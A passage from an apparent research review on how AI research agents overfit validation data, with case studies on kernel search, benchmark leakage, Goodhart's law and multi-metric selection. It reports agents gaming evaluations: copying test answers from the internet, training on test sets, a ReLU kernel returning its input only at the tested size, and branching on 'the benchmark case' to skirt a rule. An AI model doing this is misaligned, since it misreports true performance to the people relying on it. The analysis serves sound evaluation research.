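The experiment can't separate these explanations because the comparison version lacked several safeguards at once, including the fixed splits, the hidden labels and the outside scorer. "Noise" is also a broad word for what remains, since it covers both bugs, such as a scoring function that returns zero for every prediction, and over-fitting by selection, such as an agent trying several validation methods and reporting the one that gives the best score.

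Changing the splits is unlikely to explain a 15-point loss on its own. In Nagler and colleagues' random searches, drawing a new split for every configuration had no significant overall effect on test regret. Two more versions of AIRA2 would help identify the cause: one that keeps the fixed splits and outside scorer but reveals the labels, and one that hides the labels but draws a new split for every candidate.

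The decline may also be smaller than the argument assumes. The version with self-reported scores lost half a percentile point between 24 and 72 hours, but each average has a standard error of about 4 points, and the version's medal rate rose slightly. Toledo and colleagues saw AIDE's test performance decline within a day, but report that their own agents kept improving in runs of up to five days.

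### A search guided by six models

In one experiment in *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent's search almost eliminated validation error but did not improve test error. The paper measures the speed and cost of agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Running a full benchmark of such agents is expensive, so the researchers wanted a small set of tasks that would predict a model's score on the full set. They asked the coding agent to search for a good way to choose the tasks and make the prediction.

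The coding agent had the results of six models on 107 tasks. Each method it wrote had to choose 32 tasks and estimate a model's score on all 107 from that model's results on those 32. To score a method, the researchers fitted it to five of the models and measured its error on the sixth, repeating this until each model had been left out once. The agent saw this validation error and could revise its method. The researchers also tested every method on a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw.

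Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

Leaving out one model at a time usually exposes a method that only fits its training data. But the coding agent had seen all six models' results before it wrote the method, so the model left out in each round was hidden only from the fitting procedure. The agent could also choose from more than $10^{27}$ possible sets of 32 tasks out of 107, some of which will match the averages of six particular models almost perfectly by coincidence.

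The final validation error of 0.01 points was suspiciously low in itself. One task out of 107 is worth 0.93 points of a model's completion rate, so an error that small means predicting the scores to about a hundredth of a task. An estimate from 32 tasks is unlikely to be that accurate for a new model.

The search improved predictions by 2.42 points on validation but did not improve them on the seventh model, the only one used for testing, where the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. With only one test model, that rise can't show that the search made predictions worse, and the later methods might have done somewhat better on another model. The seventh model was also harder to predict from the start, so about 1.5 points of the final gap between validation and test existed before the search improved anything.

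The benchmark uses a different rule for choosing tasks. The researchers settled on it after several rounds of leaving out one model at a time, so the rule's validation results may be slightly optimistic for the same reason.

### Gaps across 18 research tasks

The losses are usually smaller when the validation data suit the task and the agent sees only scores. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks in areas such as privacy, fairness and robustness. All the agents used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor. Each agent attempted every task three times, for 324 attempts in total, and ran 100 experiments per attempt. When an attempt ended, the researchers' software took the code with the best validation score and evaluated it once on a hidden test set.

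Zou and colleagues divide each improvement over the starting code by the difference between the metric's best and worst possible scores, so that they can average across metrics. For accuracy, an improvement of 0.1 is ten percentage points. The gap in the table is the absolute difference between the improvements on validation and test data.

| Agent | How it searches | Mean test improvement | Mean validation-test gap | Gap as a share of improvement |
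|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in stages | 0.193 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 0.033 | 17% |
| AIDE | Greedy, with repair of failed scripts | 0.178 | 0.027 | 15% |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 0.045 | 30% |
| AI Scientist v1 | Separate chains of ideas | 0.132 | 0.036 | 27% |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 | 0.040 | 30% |

On average, then, the agents kept most of their validation gains on the test data. Validation results may overstate test results by less than the average gap, because the gap also counts cases where the test result was better. But the gap can also understate the drop from validation to test, because the measure scores any result below the starting code as zero. It therefore treats a validation gain that became a loss on the test set the same as one that disappeared.

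Three of the 18 tasks account for more than half of autoresearch's total improvement, and on five tasks its mean test improvement was smaller than its mean gap across all tasks. So a researcher who sees a validation gain of 0.03 on a single task can't assume it is real just because the average gain was.

The experiment also tested only the final choice from each run, so it can't measure overtuning, which requires checking whether an earlier incumbent would have done better.

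### Good solutions replaced by worse ones

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, mainly studied whether agents work better if they remember earlier tasks. They gave five agents 30 minutes per task, with access to labelled validation data but not the hidden test results. After each run, they scored every valid submission on the hidden data to see what the agents had discarded.

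In one task, an agent built on the LLM Kimi K3 had to find the formula that generated a set of numbers. It had 384 rows for training and 384 for validation. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

After about seven minutes the agent had a fairly simple formula, built around the sine of the product of two inputs. Its $R^2$ was 0.961 on the validation data and 0.593 on the hidden data. The agent then added quadratic, trigonometric and absolute-value terms in several other variables, which raised the validation $R^2$ to 0.99979. It submitted the new formula at once, but the $R^2$ on the hidden data was −1.354.

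The low hidden score was probably caused mainly by inputs outside the range of the training and validation data, rather than by bad luck with the 384 validation rows. These inputs accounted for half of the score, and some were up to three times as far from the centre. If the longer formula was almost perfect inside the range, its $R^2$ outside must have been about −3.7 to give an average of −1.354. More validation rows from the same range would not have revealed the problem to the agent.

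In another case, an agent using GPT-5.6-Sol forecast readings from an electricity system. Within five minutes it had a model with an error of 0.453 on validation data and 0.545 on hidden data. Further tuning cut the validation error to 0.417 but raised the hidden error to 1.049. The hidden data came from a later period than the data the agent could see, and performance on the validation period predicted performance on it poorly. Qin and colleagues suggest that agents should keep their best simple solution and replace it only if a new one also performs better over several different time periods.

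Qin and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate failures, so they don't show how often agents make such choices, only that an agent can make one without a long search. The agents' averages ranged from about 4 to 12 valid submissions per task, and the forecasting agent's mistaken choice was its tenth attempt.

### Validation data, labels and length of search

| Experiment | Data behind the search score | What the agent could see | Length of search | Result on unseen data |
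|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo and colleagues | Cross-validation on each competition's labelled data | Validation labels | 24 hours | Choosing by test score would add 9 to 13 points to the medal rate |
| AIRA2, self-reported scores | Splits chosen by the agent | Validation labels | 72 hours | Percentile rank stalls after 24 hours |
| AIRA2, hidden evaluation | A fixed 10% of the labelled data | Scores only | 72 hours | Percentile rank keeps rising |
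| *CUA-SPEEDRUN* | Six models | All six models' results | 34 candidates | No improvement |
| *FML-bench* | Each task's validation data | Scores only | 100 experiments | Gap of 13% to 30% of the mean improvement |
| Formula search with Kimi K3 | 384 rows from a narrow range | Validation labels | 30 minutes | $R^2$ falls from 0.593 to −1.354 |

The length of the search explains little of the variation. AIRA2 ran for three days on eight processors and kept improving, while the formula search went wrong in half an hour. The information available to the agent is a better predictor, because the worst results all come from searches in which it had the validation answers. In the compression experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents also over-fitted badly only after receiving the validation labels and an instruction to raise the validation score by any means.

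The size of the validation data also matters, measured by the number of examples of what the search is meant to predict. The task-selection search had 642 results (six models on 107 tasks), but it was meant to predict a new model's results, so it had only six relevant examples. The formula search had 384 examples of how the formula behaved within the range and none of how it behaved outside it.

These comparisons are loose because the experiments used different tasks, LLMs and measures of success. None of them varied the amount of validation data, access to the labels and the length of the search one at a time. The agents with access to labels also tended to calculate their own scores, so some of the apparent effect of the labels may come from bugs in those calculations.

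Hiding the labels also fails if the agent can find them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. They read the winning code and found problems in five of the 11. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset from the internet and built a table matching test questions to their answers. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a previous best of 0.78. On a language-understanding task, all three runs that beat the record had trained on the examples that AIRS-Bench uses as its test set.

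Comparing validation and test scores may not reveal this kind of leak, because the two scores will agree perfectly if the agent has found the answers to both sets.

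## Gains that disappear under conditions the search never measured

Even without leakage, a gain that appears in both validation and test scores can exist only under the conditions the two sets share. If a search tunes a training script on five-minute runs, a fresh sample of text gives a fair estimate of how well the script does in five minutes, but not of how well it does in an hour.

Write $g(c, z)$ for the true gain of configuration $c$ under conditions $z$, such as a model size, a dataset or a type of processor. The search measures a gain $\hat g(c, z_0)$ under conditions $z_0$, and the user applies the result under conditions $z_1$. The user's shortfall has two parts:

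$$\hat g(c, z_0) - g(c, z_1) = \underbrace{\hat g(c, z_0) - g(c, z_0)}_{\text{luck}} + \underbrace{g(c, z_0) - g(c, z_1)}_{\text{change of conditions}}$$

Retesting the winning configuration on new examples and seeds under the search conditions $z_0$ shows only how much of its measured gain was luck. Measuring how the gain depends on the conditions requires testing the configuration while varying a condition that the search held fixed.

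### Choosing what to hold out

Nobody can test every dimension, so researchers have to choose which to test based on what they want to claim. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) sorted 33 benchmarks for AI agents by how general a claim each seemed meant to support, and checked whether each held out what was needed to test that claim.

| Claim about the agent | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did so |
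|---|---|---|
| It does one task under fixed conditions | New examples from the same source | 1 of 2 |
| It does one task as conditions change | Examples from changed conditions | 4 of 10 |
| It does any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 3 of 18 |
| It works across domains | Whole domains | 0 of 3 |

Only eight of the 33 benchmarks passed, even though the survey also counted stated plans to add the right held-out set. The intended claim of many benchmarks was unclear, so the sorting is partly guesswork.

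One of the benchmarks, WebArena, has 812 tasks on copies of six websites. The leading agent at the time, STeP, completed 35.8% of them, over ten percentage points more than the next best. It used rules that its developers had written for those particular tasks. To find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, for example, it added `/user/` and the name to the site's address. This rule would fail if the site changed its address format, and testing on more tasks of the same kind on the same sites would not reveal that. As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, STeP's developers had set out to handle tasks known in advance, so the design suited their purpose, and the score is misleading only if it is taken as a measure of web browsing in general.

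Tuning to one condition isn't always a fault. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested LLM-written kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. One kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as the standard version, partly because it assumed exactly 64 channels of data, which let the compiler prepare every step in advance. Human experts do this too, and a company that always uses 64 channels gets the full benefit. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the sizes fixed in their hidden tests and changed only the numbers in the data.

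Negating the test inputs exposed an error in GPT-5.5's kernel for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, so a kernel could pass by returning its input. GPT-5.5's kernel did this whenever the input had the size used in the test, for an apparent speed-up of 374 times. Testing other sizes would have missed the error, because the kernel calculated ReLU correctly for those.

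Other faults appear only when the input size changes. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that kernels with faulty assumptions about how the data divide into blocks can pass at the benchmark's one fixed size and fail at others. A claim that a kernel works for any input therefore needs both kinds of test.

### Gallego's searches for faster kernels

The most detailed evidence on held-out conditions in a search loop comes from 22 programming tasks for Apple's graphics processors. Gallego (2026), in *Metal-Sci*, introduced ten from scientific computing, such as simulating waves or the motion of bodies under gravity. The other twelve, called Metal-ZK, come from cryptography. Three LLMs attempted the tasks: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each search worked like this:

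1. The LLM receives the task description and a working kernel, and writes a revised one.
2. The evaluation software runs the new kernel on three measured configurations, which here means three settings of the problem, such as its size. It reports speed and correctness on each.
3. The new kernel replaces the incumbent only if its score is higher. The score is the geometric mean of its speeds, each as a fraction of the hardware's limit, and is zero if any output is wrong.
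4. After the last round, the software runs the final kernel on a fourth configuration, which the search never used.

Of the 65 completed searches, 53 made the original kernel at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, which Gallego counts as a win. In 37 of those, the kernel was also at least 5% faster on the unseen configuration, sometimes with almost no loss of speedup. One cryptographic kernel ran 2.70 times as fast as the original on the measured elliptic curve and 2.71 times as fast on a different one.

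The other 16 wins, or 30%, did not transfer. Two of those kernels gave wrong results, and two ran at 0.34 and 0.23 times the original speed. Eight were 3% to 12% slower than the original, and four were within 2% of its speed.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. In two searches on the heat-flow task, no candidate beat the original kernel, so the original itself was the winner. Yet when it was compared with itself on unseen sizes, its measured speedups were 0.86 and 0.82 instead of 1. Timing was much steadier on most of the cryptographic tasks that Gallego checked, where repeated measurements of the search score typically differed by less than 1%. Noise is therefore mainly a concern for the small losses on the scientific tasks.

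### How the gains were lost

Gallego examined the code of all 16 failures and of four other wins that passed the unseen test only because the task description had revealed it.

| What happened | Wins | Example | Speed-up, measured | Speed-up, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the measured branch was tuned | 9 | Verification step, Claude | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| The unmeasured branch had an error | 2 | Random sampler, Claude | 10.6× | Wrong output |
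| The strategy suited the measured data | 3 | Sorting into buckets, Gemini | 6.87× | 1.02× |
| The hardware left no room for a gain | 2 | Wave simulation, Claude | 1.26× | 1.00× |
| The code targeted a disclosed test | 4 (counted as transfers) | Hash function, Gemini | 10.4× | 15.7× |

The verification step has a setting called the degree, which was 2 in every measured configuration and 3 in the unseen one. Claude wrote an optimised path for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and a general path for other degrees. The instructions forbade building such values into the code as constants. The kernel met this rule by reading the degree at run time and then checking whether it was 2.

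A kernel can be tuned to the measured conditions without any such check. In another task, Claude rewrote a multiplication routine to use a small table of stored values. Under the measured setting, each thread used three copies of the routine, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the original. The unseen setting needed 15 copies, which did not fit in the processor's fastest memory, and the kernel ran at 0.34 times the original speed. Claude did not mention the unseen setting in its recorded reasoning.

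The random sampler had separate versions for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, the three sizes measured in the search. It used the 32-dimension version for every other size. At 24 dimensions it therefore processed 32 entries when the data had only 24, and the spread of its samples was wrong by about ten standard errors. The search could not have detected this error because it never measured 24-dimensional problems.

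In the bucket task, the points in the measured data were spread evenly over many buckets. Gemini's kernel gave each bucket to one worker, which handled its points one after another. In the unseen data, one bucket received about 38% of the points, so the other workers waited while one worker processed them. The code does not test the data's distribution, so a reviewer could not find this problem by searching for such a test.

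Two failures should not be counted as over-fitting. The wave simulation gained most of its speed on a small grid. On the unseen grid, the original kernel already ran at 97% of what the hardware allows, so no program could have run much faster.

Gallego's experiment has no comparison group without a loop, so it doesn't establish his conclusion that selection pressure alone produces this behaviour, even though no prompt asked the models to exploit the test. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 saw the test inputs in its prompt and wrote the ReLU shortcut in a single attempt. An LLM that can see the test conditions may specialise to them from the start, and the loop then keeps the result because it scores well.

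### A Fourier transform with a slow fallback

One failure can be traced from the code to the timing. The task was to apply a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, to a cube of numbers. The cube had sides of 32, 64 or 128 in the measured configurations and 256 in the unseen one.

Computing the transform directly takes about $N^2$ operations for a line of $N$ numbers, because each of the $N$ outputs depends on all $N$ inputs. The fast Fourier transform reuses intermediate results across outputs and takes only about $N\log_2 N$ operations. The original kernel used this method at every size.

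By the tenth round, GPT-5.5 had a kernel that chose its method like this:

```
if (N == 32)        fast routine for 32
else if (N == 64)   fast routine for 64
else if (N == 128)  fast routine for 128
else                direct method
```

The three fast routines shared a table of constants that covered lines of up to 128 numbers. The routines made the kernel 2.95 times as fast as the original on the measured cubes, by far the best result of the three models.

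At size 256, the kernel used the direct method, which takes 256 multiplications per output. The fast method needs $\log_2 256 = 8$ stages, so the arithmetic per output rose about 32-fold. The kernel slowed by less than that, to 0.23 times the original speed, probably because both kernels also spend time moving data.

The output was still correct at size 256, so the kernel would have passed a correctness test there. It would also have passed a test on new random numbers in cubes of the three measured sizes, because those inputs run only the first three branches. Gemini's kernel ranked well behind on the measured sizes, with a speed-up of 1.19, but its speed-up at size 256 was 1.20.

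For a user who only transforms cubes of the three measured sizes, the gain of 2.95 times is real. The kernel could also have avoided the loss by using the original code as its fallback, but the search did not reward this, since any correct fallback would have given the same score.

### Removing the hint

Three of the cryptographic task descriptions accidentally revealed the unseen configuration. The hash-function description gave the exact settings of the final test, and Gemini wrote a fast path for them. The kernel passed with a large speed-up, which shows that Gemini could follow the description but not that the kernel would work well at other settings.

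Gallego tested the effect of these hints by running new searches on the three tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the hint removed. Four of the nine winning kernels from the searches with the hint contained a branch it had prompted, and the same four model-and-task pairs produced no such branch when the hint was removed.

Removing the hint didn't lower the success rate. Eight of nine kernels passed the unseen test without it, compared with seven of nine with it. In the hash-function task, the unseen setting used the same core calculation as the measured ones, so general code was fast there too and the special branch was unnecessary.

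The hint appeared to matter for one kernel, in a task where the unseen setting changed the arithmetic. GPT-5.5's kernel ran at 2.31 times the original speed on the unseen setting when the description revealed it, and at 0.68 times when it did not. Gallego takes this as evidence that the leak had hidden a failure to generalise. But on the same task the other two models' kernels did better without the hint: Claude's went from wrong output to a speed-up of 2.29, and Gemini's from 0.54 to 2.17. With one search per cell, differences of this size may come from chance variation in what the model wrote. The disappearance of all four branches is much stronger evidence than the change in any one speed.

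Hiding a test condition also fails if the model can predict it. In a task on chains of hashes, the unseen width was 32 bytes, a standard size in cryptography, and GPT-5.5 wrote a branch for it even without the hint. It optimised the other widths as well, so the kernel's speed-up of 20.8 on the unseen width was a genuine gain.

### Designing a held-out test

An evaluator therefore has to keep the held-out condition out of everything the agent can read, and choose one that general knowledge doesn't suggest. Standard key lengths and powers of two are poor choices. Two of Gallego's tests exposed tuned kernels because the models had written branches for powers of two and the tests used grids with sides of 192 and 1,536. A condition drawn at random from a wide range is even harder to anticipate, as Gallego's theorem on such ranges implies. The bucket task instead needed a test that changed the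 distribution of the data.

The evaluator also has to measure whatever the search is supposed to have improved. On the unseen configuration, all nine kernels whose only tuned branch was the measured one gave correct output and would have passed a test of correctness alone, but eight of them were slower than the original.

Asking the agent not to specialise is unreliable, as the degree check shows. Reading the code takes little effort and can reveal explicit branches on known values, but it would probably not have revealed that the multiplication routine ran out of fast memory. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues had two LLMs review 453 kernels that had passed the hidden tests and still beat the standard version. The LLMs agreed on only six suspicious kernels, and the researchers judged two of those to be legitimate tuning to a known size.

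One of the remaining four kernels multiplied a table of random predictions by the wrong labels. It passed because the task required only an average over about a billion entries, which was nearly the same either way. The hidden tests rescaled or negated the inputs, but this left them just as random, so the average still matched. When the researchers removed the test inputs and sizes from the prompt and asked for new kernels, all four shortcuts disappeared. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only four problems, and withholding the sizes also prevents the legitimate tuning that makes some kernels fast.

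Gallego recommends reporting the cause of each failure along with the failure rate. The 30% failure rate includes two kernels that had no room to improve and leaves out four that passed with help from a hint. Counting those four as failures would raise the rate to 38%, which is probably too high because most of the tasks' kernels also passed once the hints were gone.

### One chip and few repetitions

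All the searches ran on Apple M1 Pro chips, and most lasted 10 to 15 rounds. Nearly every combination of task and model was searched only once. If the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%. Wins on the same task share an unseen configuration, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Gallego repeated three of Claude's searches. The hash-chain kernel again transferred fully, running 17.6 times faster on both measured and unseen widths. The verification kernel again fell to 0.89 times the original speed, but this time because Claude had optimised the arithmetic for the measured number system and not the other, instead of writing a branch for degree 2. In the third search, which had previously produced the multiplication routine with the table, Claude found no improvement. Both the shortcut Claude takes and whether it finds any improvement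 can therefore vary from run to run.

The causes are also partly a matter of judgement. An LLM assigned them under written rules, and Gallego reviewed the results. A second LLM, without seeing the first one's answers, agreed on 15 of 21 cases. Two of the six disputed cases were small losses on scientific tasks, which the second LLM attributed to noise.

Each task had only one unseen configuration, which often changed several things at once. The verification task, for instance, changed both the degree and the number system. A failure shows that the gain doesn't extend to that configuration, but finding out which change caused it takes further runs. A pass shows only that the gain extends to the one configuration tested.

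### Longer training, other hardware and other data

Training length is the obvious condition to leave out of the search and test afterward for Karpathy's autoresearch and similar systems. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) adapted his set-up so that agents searched for training programs that reach a fixed quality with less time, less data or fewer updates. Each candidate trained for at most ten minutes. The researchers then retrained six of the winning programs and the original program from scratch for an hour.

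One winner reached 0.9593 bits per byte after 30 minutes, using 43% fewer tokens than the original, which needed about 48 minutes and 1.77 billion tokens to get there. The winner stayed ahead until about minute 51, five times the length of the runs in the search. But after an hour all six winners were behind. The original reached 0.9295, and the winners were between 0.9365 and 0.9765.

The likely cause is the schedule that lowers the learning rate during training. In one winner, the rate reached zero after about 24 minutes, so the model stopped learning, and its score was 0.9647 at both half an hour and an hour. A fast decline suits a ten-minute run, where the model has to settle quickly, but it wastes most of a longer run.

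Some of the ideas were still useful in longer runs. Chen and colleagues gave an agent a collection of discoveries from the short searches and let it search again with one-hour runs. The agent produced a program that reached 0.9112 with a model the same size as the original's. Because the winner was chosen using one-hour results, this doesn't show that the short-run programs would have transferred unchanged. But the result suggests that a researcher who moves to longer runs should retune the schedule before giving up on the rest of a winning program.

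Hardware can matter as much. *KernelBenchX* (2026) ran LLM-written kernels on several graphics processors and compared them with PyTorch, the standard machine-learning library. Of the kernels that gave correct results, 18% were slower than PyTorch on an Nvidia A100 and 76% on an L20. A search that times its candidates on only one processor does not measure this difference.

Changing the data does not always do so much damage. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) let an agent design neural networks separately for different kinds of data, including molecules and ordinary language. The agent arrived at a different design for each. The researchers had predicted that only about 35% of its changes would work everywhere, but all 41 did, with a loss of less than 1% when moved to another kind of data. If each change had independently had a 35% chance, the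 probability of that result would be about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. A small loss is weaker evidence for changes that made little difference to begin with, since they would do little harm anywhere. Even so, the result counts against assuming that a design is specialised just because a search found it on one kind of data.

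## Improvements in one metric that hide losses in others

A configuration whose gain on one metric holds up on new data, seeds and conditions can still be a bad choice, because the metric may hide losses. If the metric is an average, small gains for other groups can hide a large loss for one group. Anyone with the underlying data can find that loss by breaking the score down by group. The metric may also leave out something people care about, such as cost or readability, and then someone has to notice the omission and measure what is missing.

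### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the idea and Marilyn Strathern made it well known.

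*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing a metric can fail to serve the goal it stands for. The regressional variant is the winner's curse, which affects every imperfect metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to choosing a basketball team by height alone.

In the extremal variant, optimisation pushes the system into a range where the metric no longer correlates with the goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low at speeds above its design range.

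In the causal variant, someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise scores by altering the marks, without students learning more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for language models. Informative answers are often longer, so a scoring model may learn to reward length, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

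The adversarial variant involves another party with its own aims. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. Agents at Arcadia Impact did something similar when they kept resubmitting one blog post to get a lucky score.

Over-optimising a metric can be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that which of the two happens depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by a very large amount. In the earlier worked example the noise was normally distributed, so a longer search still found better configurations, though it also exaggerated their gains more. If very large discrepancies are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from them, and raising the metric further can worsen performance on the goal.

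### A fire model that failed in the boreal forests

In *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026) report a case of a loss hidden in an average. They asked an agent running GPT-5.5 to improve the part of a global vegetation model that predicts how much land burns. The agent had to find a single formula for the whole world, using inputs such as dryness, rainfall, temperature and plant productivity. It was not allowed to name regions, use latitude or longitude, add outside data or build a table of values by location.

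The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions that rarely burn. Adding a term that lowers the prediction could correct this, but the same term can also lower it in boreal forests, which do burn. In one run the agent produced two serious candidates of this kind, one tuned more aggressively than the other.

| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
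| Aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The aggressive candidate lost about 0.10 in one boreal region and 0.07 in another, yet it had the higher global score. If boreal forests made up a tenth of the global average, the other regions would need to improve by only about 0.01 to offset these losses. This failure is closest to the extremal variant, since a less aggressive version of the same idea did little harm.

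A separate monitoring program watched the run and sent a summary to a judge, which was also GPT-5.5, after each evaluation, so the agent did not make the final choice. Each serious candidate needed a record of where it helped, where it did harm, what stayed the same and which permitted input separated the helped places from the harmed ones. The judge rejected the aggressive candidate because of its regional results, and the run accepted the gentler one. The agent never saw the regional groupings used in the analysis, so it couldn't tune to them.

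The monitor could also reopen a run after the agent had stopped. In one case it rejected a result that looked finished and made the agent try combinations it had skipped. The run then kept the original model. Srinivasan and Paragiri had added a paragraph to the prompt asking the agent to borrow mechanisms from other fields, hoping this would be enough, but the agent still stopped after one shallow pass.

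The main limitation is that the reversal comes from a single certified run. The other runs also contained trade-offs that the global score hid, but there is no count of how often the audit changes the outcome. No one repeated the run without the monitor to see which candidate the agent would have chosen. The judge did not help produce the candidates, but it is the same model as the agent and may miss the same problems.

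The paper treats the gap of 0.0007 as noise and the boreal loss as real, without giving a noise level for either. Both candidates were within 0.006 of the original model on the global score, a difference the paper considers too small to claim as an improvement. The case for accepting the gentler candidate therefore depends on its repairs in the low-fire regions. An audit of many regions will find some that got worse by chance, so it needs a noise estimate for each region.

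### What a coherence score left out

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, ran autoresearch loops for twelve weeks on Amazon's book recommendations. One loop sorted millions of books into a hierarchy of clusters, and its search score was

$$0.5\,L_1 + 0.3\,L_2 + 0.2\,L_3$$

where $L_k$ is the average similarity between books that share a cluster at level $k$.

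The agent raised this score by allowing more clusters, because books in a tiny cluster are very similar to one another. But the deeper levels of the hierarchy collapsed into shelves holding one book, which are no use to someone browsing. The team limited the hierarchy's levels and added a measure of cluster usability. Even so, none of the 15 runs met all three targets, for coherence, genre purity and typical cluster size. Chandran and colleagues concluded that the targets conflict, and dealt with the problem in a separate step outside the model.

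The paper reports that coherence rose from 0.348 to 0.735. Making clusters smaller also raises coherence, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the hierarchy became more useful. The study did not check either system's score against what customers did.

Chandran and colleagues' other loop optimised a single score, how often a customer's next purchase was among six suggested books. They say the loop therefore could not have this problem, but the score did not penalise the original system for being able to suggest only about 17% of the catalogue. The agent happened to notice the gap and extended the system to nearly the whole catalogue. Because wider coverage tends to lower the purchase score, a strict rule of keeping only changes that raised the score could have discarded this improvement.

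### Do people prefer the model with the higher score?

Prolific's *When does autoresearch need a human?* compares a search metric with people's judgements. Prolific sells researchers access to study participants, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.

Claude Opus 4.7 ran Karpathy's loop to improve how a small language model was trained on pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled as better. The metric was the share of held-out pairs on which training had shifted the model towards the answer labelled as better. An untrained model scores 0.500 by definition. The loop had 50 slots of about ten minutes each, but five failed before the agent started. One experiment reached 0.508, but the agent could not reproduce that score, and the final recipe scored 0.492.

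A researcher then asked the same model, in an ordinary conversation, to review the 50 experiments and propose something new. Claude suggested training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and using only pairs with a clear difference in quality. This scored 0.628, and a version with more added weights scored 0.648. The researcher spent about five minutes on guidance.

Prolific retrained all four recipes for about an hour each. Each pair of resulting models answered 50 everyday prompts, such as requests for advice or creative writing, and 305 people made 1,507 comparisons between the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

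| Recipe | Search metric | Win rate against the untrained model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.464 | 52.7% (44.2 to 61.0) |
| Loop's final recipe | 0.492 | 52.1% (43.2 to 60.8) |
| Conversation, fewer added weights | 0.628 | 66.4% (57.6 to 74.2) |
| Conversation, more added weights | 0.648 | 59.7% (50.9 to 67.9) |

The metric separated the two better recipes from the two weaker ones. Over all the comparisons, people ranked the recipe with fewer added weights first, while it came second on the metric. The rank correlation was 0.80, but with only four recipes, a random order would score at least that high one time in six.

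Prolific concludes that the extra weights made the model seem worse to people, but the evidence is thin. When people compared the two conversation recipes directly, they chose the one with more added weights 52.1% of the time. The interval, from 43.2% to 60.9%, includes 50%, so either recipe could be the better one.

Prolific attributes the disagreement to GPT-4, which produced the labels and is known to favour long, heavily formatted answers. Participants did complain that answers were too long or rambling. This would be a case of the causal variant, but testing it would require, for instance, comparing answers of equal length. Longer training could also be the cause, because the search scores came from before the recipes were retrained. Prolific also acknowledges that the study covers only one run of the loop.

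### Four ways to use several metrics

The natural response to all these cases is to add metrics. The simplest way to use them is in a weighted sum, such as Amazon's coherence score, which gives the loop the single number it needs. The weights set how large a gain in one metric must be to offset a loss in another. In Amazon's formula, a gain of 0.02 at the top level offsets a loss of 0.05 at the third.

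A drug trial may count heart attacks, strokes and deaths together as one outcome. The US drug regulator's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2022) warns that this combined result can improve while a more serious component gets worse, so it recommends reporting the results for every component.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose three configurations score 10 and 0, 4.5 and 4.5, and 0 and 10 on accuracy and speed. Whatever the weights, one of the extremes has a weighted average of at least 5, so the balanced configuration never wins with its 4.5. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) describes Chebyshev weighting, which can select such compromises because it picks the configuration whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of 10 on both measures, the balanced configuration wins because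 its largest shortfall is 5.5, compared with 10 for the others.

Another approach is to optimise one metric and set limits on the rest:

$$\max_c\; m_1(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m_j(c) \ge m_j(c_0) - \Delta_j \;\text{ for every guard metric } j$$

Here $c_0$ is the original configuration and $\Delta_j$ is the largest acceptable loss. A limit of 0.02 on the loss in any region would have rejected the aggressive fire model automatically. But *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that good limits are hard to choose in advance without knowing the subject well. Losses also have to be measured against the original configuration, because if each new configuration may be half a point worse than the last incumbent, 20 accepted changes can add up to a loss of ten points.

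A search can also return a Pareto front without setting weights or limits. A configuration is on the front if no other improves one metric without making another worse. *Beyond SMILES* (2026), which examines agents for drug discovery, recommends this because the right balance depends on the use. A drug that is twice as potent but has a narrower safety margin may suit patients whose doses doctors can control closely.

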